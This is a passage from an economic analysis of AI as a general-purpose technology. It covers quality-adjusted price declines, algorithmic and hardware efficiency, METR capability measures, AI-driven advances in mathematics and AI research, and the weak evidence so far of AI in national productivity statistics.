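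Other estimates of this kind vary widely. In 2025, Epoch AI found that prices were falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that they fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Their estimate is lower partly because they count every token a model uses, and reasoning models can be cheap per token but generate many more tokens.

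These figures describe the gain to a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead builds a hedonic index from list prices across the market and a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). A matched-model index fell by only 7% a year, so customers who stayed with the same model gained little.

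Both Roodman and Zhu could be right, because the price of the cheapest adequate model can fall much faster than model prices in general. Zhu's index is closer to what a statistical agency would need, while Roodman's shows how much a determined buyer can save. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. But that test covered only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's data, so it is little evidence against a 13-fold fall.

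Zhu's index also depends on how large a gap in capability the benchmarks show between models. Six benchmarks showed signs that their questions had leaked into training data. Removing those benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models, but under two of the three statistical methods, the estimated price fell much more slowly. For example, if a new model costs the same as an old one and is twice as capable, the price of capability has fallen by 50%. If leaked questions exaggerated the gap and the new model is only 1.2 times as capable, the price has fallen by 17%, although the new model still ranks higher.

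Official statistics probably miss much of the improvement. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models for software in its consumer price index and makes no hedonic adjustment. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have recently risen, perhaps partly because sellers have added AI features.

### Algorithms, hardware and spending

AI models improve because developers find more efficient methods, chips get cheaper, and companies spend more on larger models and longer answers. Only more efficient methods and cheaper chips reduce the cost of a given result.

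Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make AI about three times as efficient each year. They started with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers have little room to charge more than the computing costs. Among the best-value open models, the cost of reaching a given score on the GPQA Diamond benchmark fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year, so they multiplied 4.6 by 0.7 to remove that effect, which left 3.2. That 3.2-fold gain includes the effects of better training data and of techniques such as distillation, in which developers use a large model to train a smaller one.

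The threefold figure is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8, and it applies only to models that offered the best value when they appeared. Across all open-weight models, the same calculation gives no measurable gain on GPQA Diamond. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers often pursue other goals, such as speed, so the slower rate may not mean that technical progress is slower. Still, a business using an ordinary model may not get a threefold gain every year.

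Training costs have fallen at a similar pace. Baily and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024, or fell 2.8-fold a year. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that such gains depend on scale. An earlier estimate put the gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, but the paper puts it at perhaps only 20-fold for small models, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware. Most of the gain at large scale came from the move to the transformer design. Measured algorithmic progress might therefore slow if companies stopped building larger models.

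Much of the progress may also come from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public methods and data sets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. They tested the models on fairly easy questions, so the split could differ for the largest systems.

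Baily and colleagues compare two graphics chips, the type of processor that runs most AI. A $349 chip performed 0.3 trillion calculations per second in 2007, while a $299 chip performed 15.1 trillion in 2024. The price per trillion calculations per second fell from about $1,163 to $20, which they describe as a decline of 24% a year.

This measure may understate recent gains, because AI work also depends on how fast chips can move data. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. However, Carollo and colleagues report that data-centre construction has pushed up the price of memory chips. Hardware can therefore become more expensive for a while even as its design improves.

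Spending on computing has grown at least as fast as efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that it grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include the cost of serving more customers, so they overstate the growth in spending on larger models.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. When they held the cost of running the test constant, about half of the progress among best-value models on GPQA Diamond disappeared. The share was much smaller for mathematics and software engineering. Higher spending can still produce results that later become cheap. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that a newly solved task may be expensive at first, but the cost of reaching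 the same capability then falls quickly.

### Longer tasks and better predictions

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long each task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's "50% time horizon" as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon may take only minutes on a task that takes an expert 12 hours.

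Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that AI time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks to test such a capable model.

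METR therefore added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that require judgement. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

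Pretraining loss, a second measure, avoids some of these problems. Before developers train a model to answer questions, they train it to predict the next token in a large body of text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

loss = −average of ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. This measure does not require harder questions as models improve, and extra reasoning time cannot lower a model's perplexity.

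*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of the data for METR, finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. The annual fall in perplexity went from about 2% to 14%.

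The acceleration is large, but its cause is unclear. The data cover only 13 models from one company and do not hold spending constant. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then combined two years of research with a backlog of computing power. If so, the jump partly reflects delayed spending and may not continue. AI may also be speeding up AI research, which METR examines in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

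Two broader capability indices do not show the same break. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use longer answers, which loss does not capture (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Capability can differ widely between models with roughly the same loss, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which scored 127 and 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026).

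Better predictions have not yet clearly lowered the price of a given level of quality either. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, even though much of that period came after the acceleration began. The estimate is imprecise and could be consistent with a moderate fall, but it shows why economists cannot infer prices from capabilities.

### A decade at these rates

Small differences in annual rates become large over a decade. The price of graphics-chip computing fell 58.7-fold in 17 years, so the change over ten years at the same pace is

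58.7^(10/17) ≈ 11.

The 24% that Baily and colleagues give is a logarithmic rate, equivalent to a fall of about 21% each year. Over ten years, that compounds to an 11-fold fall, whereas misreading the rate as a 24% fall each year would give nearly 16-fold.

The table applies the same calculation to the other rates, including the historical price falls for electricity and computing:

| | Fall in price per year | Fall over ten years at that rate |
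|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 1903–2000 | 2% | 1.3-fold |
| Computing, 1960–1999 | 21% | 11-fold |
| Graphics chips, 2007–2024 | 21% | 11-fold |
| AI models on sale, quality-adjusted, 2025–26 (Zhu) | 40% | 160-fold |
| AI algorithms only, 2024–25 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 67% | 59,000-fold |
| Cheapest AI at a fixed score, since 2023 (Roodman) | 92% | about 140 billion-fold |

Graphics chips have become cheaper at almost exactly the same pace as earlier computers did, so with hardware alone, AI would improve about as fast as computing has. AI's faster rates come mostly from better algorithms. They were also measured over about three years or less, whereas the historical rates held for decades. The last figure in the table is a reason to doubt that the current pace can last ten years, not a forecast.

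Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that AI's price has fallen six times as fast as computing's and 54 times as fast as electricity's did in the century to 1973. The rates in the table imply multiples of about 11 and 108 on a logarithmic scale. The exact multiples depend on the years and price series chosen, but AI's price has fallen much faster in both comparisons.

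### How much users save

Cheaper AI lowers the cost of a job only in proportion to AI's share of that cost:

percentage saved = AI's share of the cost × percentage fall in AI's price.

Suppose a law firm spends $100 reviewing a contract, with $2 going to AI, $58 to a lawyer who checks the result, and $40 to everything else. If AI becomes 13 times cheaper, the firm saves $1.85, and even free AI would save it only $2.

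Most firms are probably in a similar position. The median Ramp customer that paid for AI spent $15.70 per employee in September 2026, so cheaper AI could directly save it at most that much per employee each month. When American factories adopted electric power, they likewise gained far more from rearranging their machines than from cheaper energy.

Making AI more reliable can save users more money than making it cheaper. If a more reliable model halved the time the lawyer spent checking but cost twice as much to run, the law firm would still save $27. Reliability therefore matters more than price to many users. When a model succeeds only half the time on 12-hour tasks, someone still has to find out which attempts failed, and models' weakness in judgement suggests that checking will remain expensive in some kinds of work. Baily and colleagues also mention regulation, skill shortages and high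 adoption costs, obstacles that cheaper tokens don't automatically reduce.

Price matters much more to heavy users, such as the top 1% of Ramp's AI buyers. A 13-fold price drop would save them most of what they spend on AI if they did not increase their use. Price also matters for work that firms would never have paid people to do. Suppose a company wants AI to read a million old customer complaints, and each takes as much computing as one GPQA Diamond question. The job would have cost $300,000 at o3's price in January 2025 and would cost $400 at GPT-5.6 Luna's price.

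## Whether AI leads to further inventions

AI could lead to further inventions in two ways. Companies in application sectors could use it to create new products, processes and ways of organising work, much as factory owners redesigned their buildings around electric motors. AI could also make research more productive, as the microscope did. In 2026, AI clearly did this in mathematics and very probably in AI development. There is much less evidence that application sectors are innovating with AI, because most well-known products built on AI come from AI companies.

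### Who makes the new products

Baily and colleagues describe many innovations that followed generative AI. One is ChatGPT, which gave people an easier way to use models OpenAI had already built. Others are Google's NotebookLM, which turns a user's documents into an interactive discussion; Microsoft's Copilot for office work; and Anthropic's Claude Code, which can edit and test software on its own.

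All of these come from companies that develop AI models. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, they are closer to improvements in the core technology than to innovations by its users. A chipmaker that offers better design tools makes its chips easier to use, but someone still has to design the hearing aid that contains them. Nvidia's Isaac software, which helps robots map their surroundings, is a similar tool. A warehouse robot that another company builds with Isaac would be an innovation by an application sector.

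Some of the other examples come closer, such as AI agents that can book medical appointments, follow up on treatment and submit insurance claims, and deep learning systems that can adjust production lines to save energy. But Baily and colleagues do not report how many hospitals or factories use such systems, so the examples show that these uses are possible, not how common they are.

New firms are also building on AI, including many in the Stripe index. Some add little, such as those that resell a chatbot under their own name. Others create something a model developer could not easily copy, for example by connecting a model to hospital records, satisfying regulators and changing how nurses take notes. The index's revenue figures combine both kinds of firm.

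Software is the hardest case to classify because it is both a sector that applies AI and the AI industry's own line of work. A company that uses AI to write a better payroll program is innovating for its customers, even if its programmers work just like those at OpenAI. Software development accounts for most of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, so anyone who leaves it out will find far less innovation.

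Few firms have reorganised their work around AI. The Census Bureau's figures imply that about 3% of all firms had developed new workflows for it. Earlier AI systems worked best in companies that gave mixed teams access to data from every department. Baily and colleagues say it is an open question whether other firms will make similar changes for generative AI.

Patents on older AI are more encouraging. *AI as a new emerging technological paradigm* (Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues, 2024) covers 23,915 companies and other applicants worldwide that held at least one AI patent from 2000 to 2016. AI invention shifted from the core computing and communications industries towards other services, and young and small applicants gained ground. One would expect this if industries that use AI were inventing for themselves. However, the data under-represent applicants from the United States, where most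 AI patents were associated with computer manufacturing, and they end six years before ChatGPT was released.

### From hybrid corn to machine learning

Double-cross hybridisation, the original example of an invention in the method of invention, dates from about 1918. Breeders still had to use it to develop each local variety before farmers had hybrid corn to plant (Evenson and Kislev, 2005), so good hybrids reached different parts of the United States at very different times. Farmers then had to adopt them. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a separate logistic curve to adoption in each state and crop district. An invention of this kind therefore raises output only after people have used it to invent something and others have adopted the result.

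Cockburn and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning. Much research is an expensive search, and a model that predicts where to look can make it cheaper. Suppose a laboratory pays $1,000 to test each compound and one in a thousand works, so each success costs $1 million. If a model picks out compounds of which one in a hundred works, the cost per success falls to $100,000. The same approach could help chemists, metallurgists and plant breeders, provided they have data to train a model.

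Cockburn and colleagues found that scientific papers shifted markedly after 2009 towards applying learning methods to particular problems. This shows that researchers were interested in the methods, but not that they discovered more for the same money. Cockburn and colleagues also expected companies to race for control of important data sets, and recommended that governments encourage data sharing.

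Baily and colleagues describe possible uses of generative AI at most stages of research, from repairing blurred telescope images to drafting grant applications, but their evidence that researchers benefit is thin. Since 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI close to words such as "research" or "discover" in calls with investors. There are thousands of public companies, though, and mentioning AI doesn't show that a company's research has benefited from it. Scientists also account for a much larger share of Claude use than of the workforce. Baily and colleagues say it is still unclear whether AI saves scientists time on writing once they have checked and edited its drafts.

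### More papers, fewer topics

The largest study of AI in science is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which Hao, Xu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. They used a language model to find research that relied on AI among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders more than a year earlier.

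Much of that gap may have nothing to do with AI. Ambitious scientists at well-funded laboratories probably adopt new tools first, and they would publish more anyway. The comparison therefore cannot show how much AI raises a given scientist's output.

Hao and colleagues also found that AI use reduced the range of topics scientists studied by 4.6% and their engagement with one another's work by 22%. A likely reason is that AI works best on questions with plenty of data, which draws researchers towards established fields. This could limit innovation spawning. The microscope, for example, mattered largely because it opened new fields. But a 4.6% loss of breadth is small, and would be worth accepting if AI caused even a modest part of the difference in output.

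Protein-structure prediction is the best-known case of AI changing a laboratory science. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the protein's sequence of amino acids. By 2022, its developers had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many as biologists had worked out by experiment.

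An Innovation Growth Lab analysis, which DeepMind publicised in 2025, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Clinical articles were also twice as likely to cite research linked to AlphaFold 2. Its predictions seem to have made experiments more worthwhile instead of replacing them, which resembles innovational complementarity. However, the increase in submissions may partly reflect the most productive laboratories adopting AlphaFold first, and a citation in a clinical article does not show that the research led to a treatment.

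Reliable evidence from industrial laboratories is even scarcer. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 working paper, reported that scientists at a large American company discovered 44% more materials after they received an AI tool. It drew wide attention because the company had supposedly introduced the tool to teams in random order, which would have made the comparison unusually good. In May 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the author had been a student, announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings, so economists still lack a sound study of this kind.

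### Mathematics in 2026

In mathematics, the rise in resolved problems is too large for selection effects to explain. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the AI risk researcher djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and at least 68 times the average rate for those years. The previous record for a single year was four.

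AI was involved in nearly all of the recent results on leading mathematical problems. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes djbinder's figures for the top 300 problems. Of these, 95 were resolved in 2026, seven of them by people working without AI. The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

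OpenAI's release of 372 results in early October gives an idea of what it costs to do mathematical research with AI. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%, so it fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Each result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total was $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 per result. Even the higher figure is less than two months' pay for a mathematician who earns $100,000 a year.

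Counterexamples, which a computer might find by brute force, made up only 21% of OpenAI's results. djbinder found that among the top 300 problems, they made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Mathematicians care a great deal about the problems on djbinder's list, but the answers may not be valuable to the economy. One of OpenAI's results is a slightly faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use constantly to process sound and images. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) does not expect anyone to use the new algorithm soon, and knows of no direct practical application for any of the 372 results. Aaronson still expects some of the ideas to have practical value once mathematicians understand them and use them elsewhere.

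Mathematical proofs produced by AI could take a while to lead to practical uses, because people cannot read proofs as fast as AI can produce them. The mathematician Terence Tao argues that someone still has to check proofs, explain them and help others understand them, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Computers can already do much of the checking. AI may also take over more of the explaining, which would shorten the delay while people work to understand the proofs.

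### AI research at Anthropic

AI developers are the other group whose research has clearly changed. In late 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

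The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks.

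METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If the rate of progress doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, then without AI's help Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Readers cannot check that guess. METR reports that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that the supporting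 analysis was also redacted. Public evidence reasonably supports the doubling, but readers mostly have to trust METR's judgement about how much of it is due to AI.

The acceleration is also much clearer when unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Other companies cannot yet use the unreleased models, so they have not benefited from the part of the acceleration that appears only in those models.

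Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the rate of AI progress requires far more than doubling what researchers get done. AI improves through more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. If compute still adds one unit, raising the total from two units to four requires algorithms to contribute three units, three times their normal rate.

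Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally,

speed of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × compute for experiments).

With the same compute, doubling the speed takes four times as much research labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra allows for this whole range, adds something because the easiest discoveries come first, and arrives at about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI gives them a twelvefold boost.

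The tenfold figure depends on assumptions that are hard to test, especially that labour and experiments are equally important. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, argues that faster coding can let developers test more ideas without making them better at choosing good ones. If the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit. But if Cotra is roughly right, then in a field where every experiment runs on a computer, ten times as much research labour only doubles progress.

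### From research results to economic growth

Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI already appears to be speeding up research and development in general. Their examples are the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, AlphaFold, and AI coding tools that help improve AI. These are impressive, but none comes from industries such as car making, chemicals or banking.

For a discovery to raise output, someone has to turn it into a product or process, show that it works, build it at scale and persuade people to use it. AI may speed up only some of these steps. If s is the share of the total time that AI affects and k is how many times faster it makes that part, then

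overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k).

Suppose a new drug takes ten years, with three years to find a molecule and seven for safety tests, clinical trials and approval. If AI makes the search ten times faster, the total falls to 7.3 years. Even an instant search would leave seven years. AI could help more by choosing better molecules. If two in ten drugs passed their trials instead of one in ten, companies would test half as many for each one that reached patients.

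Fields where a computer can check the answer have an advantage at the research stage too. If an AI has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

A computer can very quickly reject an AI model's failed proofs if they are written in Lean, a language that lets it check every step. A chemist who needs two weeks to test each compound would take about 19 years to test 500. Developers can also use automatic checks to train a model on millions of practice problems, which is far harder when checking each answer requires an experiment.

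Existing factories also delay the adoption of new inventions, as they did when unit drive spread mainly through new buildings. Even if an AI designed a better factory today, owners would not replace their existing ones sooner unless the savings exceeded the cost of rebuilding.

Some of the slow fields may speed up. Baily and colleagues mention "digital twins", computer models of physical systems on which researchers can test drugs or materials before making them. AlphaFold's predictions can sometimes replace experiments, but its developers could train and test it on a public archive of protein structures that biologists had been building since 1971. No comparable archive records how thousands of untried drugs affect the human body, so companies still have to run trials to find out.

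## What productivity data show

Controlled studies show that AI can speed up particular tasks, sometimes by a lot. The gains are harder to find in companies' results and harder still in national statistics. American labour productivity has grown faster since 2023 than from 2005 to 2022, but AI probably accounts for only a small part of the acceleration.

### Time saved on a task

One of the clearest gains comes from customer support. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave its support staff an AI assistant. The assistant raised their productivity by about 14% on average. Novices gained much more and the most experienced workers very little, as Frey (2026) notes in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*.

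Results for software developers conflict. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues report randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with a coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, though the estimate was imprecise. In a smaller trial by METR, 16 experienced developers working on open-source software they knew well took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025.

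Today's models are far better than those of early 2025, so the 19% is a poor guide to current tools. But the developers in the trial wrongly believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, so surveys that ask workers how much time they save may be far off.

Frey attributes the different results partly to the effort needed to check AI's work. Support replies are standardised and easy to judge, whereas a change to a large program can look right and still break something. If someone is responsible for the result, the net gain is the time saved on the draft minus the time spent checking it.

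Some studies may count time as saved when workers have only postponed the work. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, distinguishes time saved on the clock from time saved over the whole workflow, up to the point where someone uses the result. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who overestimates an AI's reliability by a factor of m loses

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

minutes, where κ is the average time it takes to find an error. Suppose κ is 10 minutes and m is 3. The reviewer stops checking about 11 minutes too early (10 × ln 3), and the extra errors that slip through cost 20 minutes later (10 × 2). A study that timed only the reviewer would record a gain of 11 minutes, when the real result was a loss of 9. This is theory, and Lijo's one experiment tested AI reviewers, not people.

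### From tasks to firms

A faster task raises a firm's output only if the rest of the work keeps up. If lawyers draft contracts 10% faster but one busy manager still has to approve each one, the firm may sign no more contracts than before. Soto and colleagues suggest that bottlenecks like this are one reason the gains in experiments have not led to a visible gain in national productivity. They also point out that results for information-sector jobs may not apply to industries such as construction, where the work is very different.

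Evidence from large American companies is weak. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds no significant link between AI adoption and revenue per employee from 2016 to 2025. But only 5.7% of the firms had adopted AI deeply by 2025, meaning they used it to carry out everyday business processes. Technology companies accounted for two thirds of the most advanced adoption. With so few heavy users in other industries, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

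European firms show a clearer gain. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) estimates that adopting AI raised their labour productivity by about 4%, with no fall in employment. Firms may adopt AI because they are already doing well, so the study used adoption among similar American firms to isolate AI's effect. This helps, but industries where AI spreads quickly in both Europe and America may also have been growing faster for other reasons.

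Executives' reports are less favourable. Most of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia saw no effect on productivity. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. But productivity can rise while profits stay the same if competition forces firms to pass their savings on to customers.

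Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found in *AI, Productivity, and Work* that American executives were more positive, but that measured gains were smaller than the gains they perceived. According to Fortune (2026), the Federal Reserve has attributed this gap to "delayed output realizations", which would mean that the extra revenue is still to come. METR's trial suggests a simpler explanation, that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by following the same firms for a few years, since delayed revenue should eventually arrive.

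Baslandze and colleagues also report that the gains seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than cost cutting. This is what one would expect from a general-purpose technology, but a count of the new products would make the evidence more convincing.

### How large a gain to expect

Even if AI works well, light use limits its effect on the whole economy. A rough estimate is

rise in labour productivity = share of workers using AI × share of their hours spent using it × extra output per hour of use.

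In late 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs. Suppose they used it as much as the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed, for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week. The result then depends on how much more they got done in those hours:

| Extra output per hour of AI use | Rise in labour productivity | Average per year over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0.2% | 0.07 percentage points |
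| 50% | 0.8% | 0.3 percentage points |
| 100% | 1.5% | 0.5 percentage points |

In the last row, AI doubles people's output while they use it but adds only half a percentage point to annual growth.

The calculation assumes that workers turn all the time they save into extra output. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that some published estimates make the same assumption. If half the saved time went into longer breaks or work that nobody needed, the gains would be half as large. The estimate could also be too low, because the formula leaves out AI systems that work without a person operating them, and some workers use AI far more than executives do.

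Gains of this size are small compared with ordinary revisions to the statistics. The first official estimate put American labour productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 3.6%, as reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). A month later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised it to 4.9%. The estimate of growth over the full year rose from 2.1%, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, to 2.4%. That revision of 0.3 percentage points is as large as the annual gain in the middle row of the table.

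Suppose annual productivity growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The average over n years then has a standard error of 1.5/√n. For a half-point rise in growth to equal two standard errors, the usual threshold, economists would need

(2 × 1.5 / 0.5)² = 36

years of data. A rise of a full point would take nine years. National statistics alone therefore cannot show whether AI has had an effect of the size that current use implies.

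### What is behind the recent pickup

The 4.9% rate was the highest since the third quarter of 2020, but longer averages are more informative. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts productivity growth at 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019. The average since 1947 is 2.2%, so growth has roughly returned to its long-run average after an unusually weak period.

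The pickup is also uneven. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 5.0% in nonfinancial corporations and fell by 0.1% in manufacturing, although the bureau measures manufacturing output differently. Whatever is raising productivity elsewhere has not yet raised it in manufacturing, where few firms use AI in production.

Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, breaks down the growth in business output per hour using data from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco:

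| Average annual growth | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Total factor productivity | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Output per hour has grown one percentage point faster since 2023, but total factor productivity accounts for only 0.2 points of the difference. Investment, which gives each worker more equipment and software, and utilisation, which is how hard firms run their workers and machines, together account for more than half. Higher utilisation can raise output per hour without any improvement in methods, as when a restaurant serves more customers with the same staff on a busy night.

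AI could still have caused some of the investment, because the data-centre boom adds to the country's capital whether or not other sectors gain from using AI. That effect would fade if construction slowed.

The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* reports that total factor productivity grew by 1.1% over the four quarters to mid-2026. But utilisation rose by about 1.5%, so productivity adjusted for utilisation fell by 0.42%.

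That fall is weak evidence against a productivity gain from AI, because the adjusted measure is very noisy. It went from growing at an annual rate of 2.35% in the third quarter of 2025 to shrinking at 2.19% in the second quarter of 2026, and technology is unlikely to have got worse that quickly. The adjustment is also an estimate, because nobody can observe workers' effort directly. Li's average of 0.7% since 2023 is more reliable and shows a small improvement. Neither figure includes the strong third quarter of 2026.

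Official statistics may also miss some of AI's benefits. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so falling prices can distort the figures. If an accounting firm uses AI to prepare the same number of tax returns and halves its price, statisticians will record a fall in output unless they account for the whole price cut.

### Whether AI caused it

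Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, conclude in their Federal Reserve staff paper that AI's effect on national productivity growth appears small so far, and that the pickup in growth probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects, so they disagree with more optimistic economists mainly about timing.

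Brynjolfsson reads the same pickup as an early effect of AI. According to Fortune (2026), he pointed to the government's February 2026 revision of the number of jobs created in 2025, which cut the estimate from 584,000 to 181,000. Fewer workers had produced the country's output than statisticians had thought, so productivity must have been higher. But the 403,000 jobs removed from the estimate were only about a quarter of one per cent of American employment. The revision also doesn't show what caused the change, since firms can hire fewer people by working their existing staff harder.

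Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, sees no sign of AI in statistics on employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the "Magnificent 7" technology firms.

Researchers can also estimate whether the economy has entered a period of sustained high productivity growth, whatever the cause. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) does this with a statistical model of lasting shifts between high and low growth. At the end of 2025, the model gave a 57% probability of high growth based on labour productivity, but only 21% based on total factor productivity adjusted for utilisation.

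The two measures diverged similarly in the mid-1990s, just before the benefits of computing became clear. When the researchers ran the model on data ending in 1997, the results were also uncertain, and labour productivity again gave the more optimistic result. This episode shows that a real boom can look doubtful at first, but it does not show how often a similar pattern appears and no boom follows.

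Comparing industries is a better test of whether AI is responsible, because if it is, industries that use more AI should have sped up more. Li found that they generally had not. Professional services contributed more to productivity growth in 2024–25 than it had in 2006–19, but information, finance and education, which also use a lot of AI, did not. Soto and colleagues found that productivity grew faster in industries highly exposed to AI than in others, but that the trends for high, medium and low exposure had stayed fairly consistent over time.

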